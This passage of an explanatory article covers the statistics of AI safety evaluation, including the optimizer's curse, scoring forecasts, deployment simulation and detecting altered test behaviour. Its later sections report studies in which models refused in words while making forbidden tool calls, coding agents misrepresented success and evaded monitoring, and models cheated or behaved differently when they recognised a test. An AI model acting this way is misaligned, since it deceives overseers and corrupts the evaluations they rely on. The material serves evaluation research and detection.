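|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 5% | 0.32 | 14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Improved | 20% | 5% | 0.21 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Strict | 10% | 20% | 0.13 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The improved test is better than the original for every developer. The strict test is better for a developer who fears a harmful release and worse for one who mainly fears delay, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank it against either of the others.

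The tests could be ranked by how many bits of information they provide, but that ranking would not always be useful. On average, the original test provides 0.27 bits about whether the model is acceptable, and the strict test provides 0.25. But if L is 10, the strict test is worth almost three times as much. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, quotes Ronald Howard's explanation that losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for dinner carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable.

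If one test is better than another for everyone under Blackwell's ordering, any number of independent runs of it is also better than the same number of runs of the other. But the ordering is much harder to satisfy when there are more than two possibilities. In one of Blackwell's examples with three possibilities, a tiny change to a test's pass probabilities breaks the ordering. Since a model can be unsafe in many ways, probably few safety tests are better than others for everyone.

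Pass-fail marks are never more useful than the scores they came from, because anyone with the full scores can apply the cut-off and get the marks. The marks can be equally useful if the scores contain nothing else relevant to the decision. Kaur makes the related point that relabelling or aggregating results can't add evidence.

This guarantee applies only to the full set of scores, used correctly. The mean score is also a summary, and in an earlier example it ranked two models wrongly when the pass-fail marks ranked them correctly. The guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons between different judges. An expert's pass-fail marks can easily be more useful than detailed scores from a judge who misses most of the harm.

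### Why the chosen model looks better than it is

The winner's curse, which inflates the scores of leading models, also affects estimates of how much a release is worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who estimate the value of several options and pick the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the choice may still be right even though its estimated value is too high.

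The error can lead to a bad release. Suppose three models each have a true failure rate of 1%, a benefit of 1 per use and a cost of 120 per failure. Each has a true net value of 1 − 0.01 × 120 = −0.2 per use, so the developer should release none of them. If each model answers 1,000 items, the one with the fewest failures will have about 7.4 on average. At that rate, its net value appears to be 1 − 0.0074 × 120, or about 0.11, so releasing it looks worthwhile.

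On 1,000 fresh items, the winner should fail about ten on average, which would correct the estimate. But if the developer keeps moving to the next model until one does well on a fresh test, the bias returns.

Xu and colleagues measured the bias on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, choosing the leader on one half and rescoring it on the other. The average gap between the leader's two scores was 2.38 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced it to 0.73. Larger tests also reduce the bias, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks private doesn't remove the bias, because it comes from chance and not from developers training on the test.

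Smith and Winkler confirm in a 2007 correction to their paper that the overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. They recommend a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what the evaluator expected beforehand. The adjustment is stronger for models with less data, so it can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model failed none of 100 items and another failed 4 of 2,000. If experience with similar models counts as 500 extra items with five failures for each model, the estimated failure rates are 5/600, or 0.83%, for the first model and 9/2,500, or 0.36%, for the second.

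### Combining several safety criteria

There may be no single safest model when there is more than one safety criterion, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Here are four invented candidates.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5% | 12% |
| Model 2 | 1% | 4% |
| Model 3 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Model 4 | 3% | 1% |

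One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Model 2 dominates Model 3, so the developer can drop Model 3 without deciding how the two kinds of mistake compare. Dominance can't rank the other three models.

Weighting the two kinds of mistake can help choose between the models. Let w be how many times worse one percentage point of harmful answers is than one point of needless refusals. The total loss is then 0.5w + 12 for Model 1, w + 4 for Model 2 and 3w + 1 for Model 4. Model 2 has the lowest loss if w is between 1.5 and 16, Model 4 if w is lower, and Model 1 if w is higher. People who disagree widely about w may therefore still agree on Model 2.

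The weight w must account for how common each kind of request is. If a harmful answer is 400 times as bad as a needless refusal, but harmless requests are 50 times as common as harmful ones, w is 400/50 = 8. A plain average of the two rates sets w to 1, which would favour Model 4. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) has stakeholders state such weights, then uses them to choose between launching a change and rolling it back.

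With minimum requirements, unlike weights, a good result on one criterion can't make up for a bad one on another. If a model may answer at most 2% of harmful requests and refuse at most 5% of harmless ones, Models 2 and 3 qualify, and the developer should choose Model 2 because it dominates Model 3. If the first limit is 0.5%, no model qualifies and the developer should release none of them.

It often makes sense to set minimum requirements for severe harms and use weights to choose among the models that meet them. The requirements may come from several groups, such as a safety team and a compliance team. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find a random mixture of configurations that satisfies everyone when no single configuration does. Suppose only Models 1 and 4 are available, and the limits are 2% for harmful answers and 7% for needless refusals.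 Neither model meets both limits, but sending each request to one of them at random would give average rates of 1.75% and 6.5%, which are within the limits.

Such a mixture meets the limits only on average. A user who wants a harmful answer could keep trying until a request reached Model 4. If a model must never give working instructions for a nerve agent, every model in the mixture has to meet that requirement.

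## Whether test results predict behaviour in deployment

Candidate A passed all 500 test items, which puts its failure rate below about 0.6% on prompts drawn in the same way. The result sets no limit on how often A fails on other prompts. Kaur proves this with a counterexample in which all of a model's failures come from a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of the model's use. A model that gave harmful answers only in Swahili could pass every item in an English test and still fail often in an app for Swahili speakers.

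An evaluator therefore needs an assumption that links the test to real use. One option is to assume that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Each kind of failure is then at most c times as common too, so

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate on the test

If c is 10, A's upper bound rises from 0.6% to 6%. If users send a kind of prompt that the suite doesn't contain, no value of c is large enough, so there is no bound. The model, its instructions and its tools also have to be the same in the test and in use.

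### How the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking

Rankings also depend on the mix of prompts, as with models X and Y in the first section. Suppose two models, J and K, both answer chat requests and carry out longer tasks as agents.

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on chat requests | 0.2% | 1% |
| Failure rate on agent tasks | 5% | 2% |
| Overall rate in a suite with 10% agent tasks | 0.68% | 1.1% |
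| Overall rate in a product with 40% agent tasks | 2.12% | 1.4% |

If s is the share of agent tasks, J's overall failure rate is 0.2 + 4.8s percent and K's is 1 + s percent. The rates are equal when s is 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. J is safer below that share and K is safer above it.

If an evaluator reports the two failure rates separately, each buyer can weight them by their own mix of tasks. But the suite needs enough items of each kind. If 50 of 500 items are agent tasks, J would fail two or three of those on average and K would fail one, which is too small a difference to tell J and K apart.

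Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used shared distinctive words, and another used a neural network's representation of sentence meaning. On both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to real queries (0.057 and 0.055). On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

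This comparison covers only ordinary use. A suite of attacks is supposed to differ from everyday questions, and it might closely resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Differences in wording also don't show how much failure rates differ, since a model might refuse harmful requests equally well in testing and deployment.

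Developers can build tests from failures they have seen in deployment. OpenAI did this after incidents with a long-running agent, and found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. It recommends that tests match the mix and length of real tasks.

### Models that refuse in words but still act

Even a test with realistic requests can record the wrong part of the response. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models simulated jobs in fields such as finance and law, with tools that returned invented personal data. Users asked, often with a jailbreak, for data the models weren't allowed to fetch. The researchers used fixed rules to check each tool call and a text search to find refusals in the final message.

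Even when instructed to check that every action was authorised, the models refused in words but made a forbidden tool call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. A test that checked only the final message would pass all 219. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs in which it refused, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these refusals may have been sincere, because a model could have fetched the data, which was itself forbidden, and only then recognised the problem and declined to go further.

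Checking tool calls can also mislead, because a model passes if it uses no tools. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. When a model used at least one tool, it avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs, across all six models. Claude's lead might therefore shrink considerably in a product that can't work without tools.

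### Scoring a test as a forecast

A developer can check whether a test predicts behaviour in use by treating its results as forecasts. Before release, the developer records an expected failure rate for each kind of harm and chooses the judge that will identify failures. After release, the developer applies the same judge to a random sample of real conversations and compares the observed rates with the forecasts. The forecasts should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the new model will fail as often as the last one.

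Some evaluators already measure failures in deployment. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved its work.

Real use produces only passes and fails, so nobody observes the true failure rate directly. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Here are two proper rules for a forecast failure probability of p.

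| | Penalty after a failure | Penalty after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | p² |

If the true failure rate is q, the expected log loss of a predicted rate p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (p − q)/[p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. The expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is also lowest at p = q.

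A scoring rule that seems just as reasonable can reward a false forecast. Suppose a model fails with probability q, a forecaster puts that probability at p, and the penalty is 1 − p after a failure and p after a pass. The expected penalty is then q + p(1 − 2q). If q is below one half, this is lowest when p is zero, so the forecaster does best by claiming that the model never fails.

Both proper scoring rules give the honest forecast the best expected score, but they penalise errors about rare failures very differently. The next table assumes a true failure rate of 1%.

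| Forecast | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.00998 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.00990 |
| 10% | 0.127 | 0.01800 |

If a developer forecasts a failure rate of 0.1% and the actual rate is 1%, the error raises the log loss by 25% but raises the Brier score by only 0.00008, or less than 1%. The Brier score penalises a tenfold overestimate 100 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate, while log loss penalises it about five times as heavily. Log loss is therefore usually the better choice for rare failures.

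The Brier score can still distinguish the forecasts of 0.1% and 1% if there are enough outcomes. The developer would need about 2,000 responses for the average difference in their scores to reach two standard errors, compared with about 1,100 using log loss.

Forecasts of much rarer failures are hard to check under either rule. If the true rate is 0.001% and the forecast is ten times too low, the expected log loss rises by only 0.000014, and detecting the mistake would take about a million responses. An average over many kinds of harm therefore mostly reflects the common ones, so a test could predict insults well, be badly wrong about weapons and still get a good average.

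Log loss also imposes an infinite penalty on a forecast of zero if a single failure occurs, so Candidate A's developer should forecast a small positive rate, such as the 0.1% that the Jeffreys prior gives.

### Simulating a deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, is the most thorough check of this kind. It used ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed and each conversation cut off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next response, and a judge model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of how often it would occur in real use.

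The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They compared these forecasts with two alternatives. One came from OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

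Simulation was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, but in real use the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

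Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
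| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored the rates with log loss. Simulation beat the previous model's rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66). The average depended heavily on the most common behaviours, and without the row on false facts, simulation would have had the lower average loss. Simulation also beat the challenging prompts on six of the nine behaviours that both methods covered (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, which weakens the evidence.

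The forecast for the calculator behaviour was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging because engineers can fix those differences. If the simulation had matched the product exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

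A simulation of one million conversations probably won't include a failure that happens once in ten million. The same judge also marked the simulated and the real responses, so a failure the judge always misses would be absent from both rates, and the forecast would look accurate.

OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but probably not good enough to choose between two similar candidates.

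Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. In a test on coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a second model with access to the original code and records of past tool calls made up the results of new calls. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since used deployment simulation on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated internal tasks.

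### When a model recognises a test

Realistic prompts also make a test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated conversations was much closer to this than to the rates for ordinary tests.

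Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails 1% of requests normally and 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 99% of test items and 5% of real requests, it will fail about 0.11% of test items and 0.96% of real requests. A second model that fails 0.5% of both would fail more than four times as often as the first on the test, but about half as often in use. Adding test items wouldn't correct the ranking, because the error isn't due to chance.

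There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the researcher added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls these results, which come from one task, very tentative.

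Models can also do worse in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six had lower success rates in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real situations. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is less safe than it appears in tests.

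Recent system cards report that models are often aware of being tested. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found this awareness in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic's researchers looked at the model's internal activity and counted an audit only if the awareness seemed to affect a choice the model made. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers can't adjust the results for test awareness without that estimate.

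Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI lists test awareness in the model's system card as one of the limits on what its alignment tests show. The figures for Astra and Mythos 5.2 come from different methods, so they don't show which model is more aware of being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

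### Looking for suspicious patterns of passes

A model that changes its behaviour during a test may leave an unusual pattern of passes and fails. Person-fit statistics, which psychologists use to look for cheating or careless answers in human exams, measure how surprising a pattern is. They start from the log-probability of a model's marks under the two-parameter model, where P is the chance of passing each item and x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

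l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

The statistic l<sub>z</sub> is the log-likelihood of a model's pass-fail pattern, minus the value expected at the model's estimated ability, divided by the standard deviation. A very negative value means the pattern is improbable for a model of that ability.

Suppose a suite has five easy items that a model should pass 90% of the time and five hard ones that it should pass 30% of the time, all with the same discrimination. One model passes all the easy items and one hard item, and another passes two easy items and four hard ones. Both pass six items and get the same estimated ability. The log-likelihood of a response pattern, l, has an expected value of −4.7 and a standard deviation of 1.7. The first pattern has an l of −3.2, so its standardized value, l<sub>z</sub>, is 0.9. The second has an l of −12.3 and an l<sub>z</sub> of −4.4, which is very suspicious.

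Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 HarmBench items. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, on every item or only some. They flagged any run with an l<sub>z</sub> below −0.87, a cut-off that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

| When the model became more cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
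| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

Person-fit works poorly when a model becomes more cautious on every item, because its marks then look like those of an ordinary, safer model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected this change in 84% of the runs where it occurred by measuring the model's ability again with 40 items and comparing the result with an earlier estimate. Person-fit and this comparison together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type.

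These rates come from only about 30 runs of each type. The 10% false-alarm rate is also high if few models are altering their behaviour. If five models in 100 altered their behaviour selectively, person-fit would flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten ordinary models. Adding the ability comparison would catch more altered models but could add false alarms. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model rather than evidence that it is deceptive.

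Comparing new test results with earlier ones can also reveal that a company has changed the model behind a service. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's TruthfulQA results changed on 33.6% of items over two months, compared with about 2% when they simply repeated the test. A safety result for the earlier version might be a poor guide to how the new one behaves.

The larger weakness is that the researchers changed the models' behaviour with instructions, not training. A model trained to evade detection might vary its answers more carefully. Comparing abilities also requires an earlier estimate, made when the model was behaving normally. If the model has recognised every test since its first version, the old and new estimates will agree, and the comparison will not reveal a problem.
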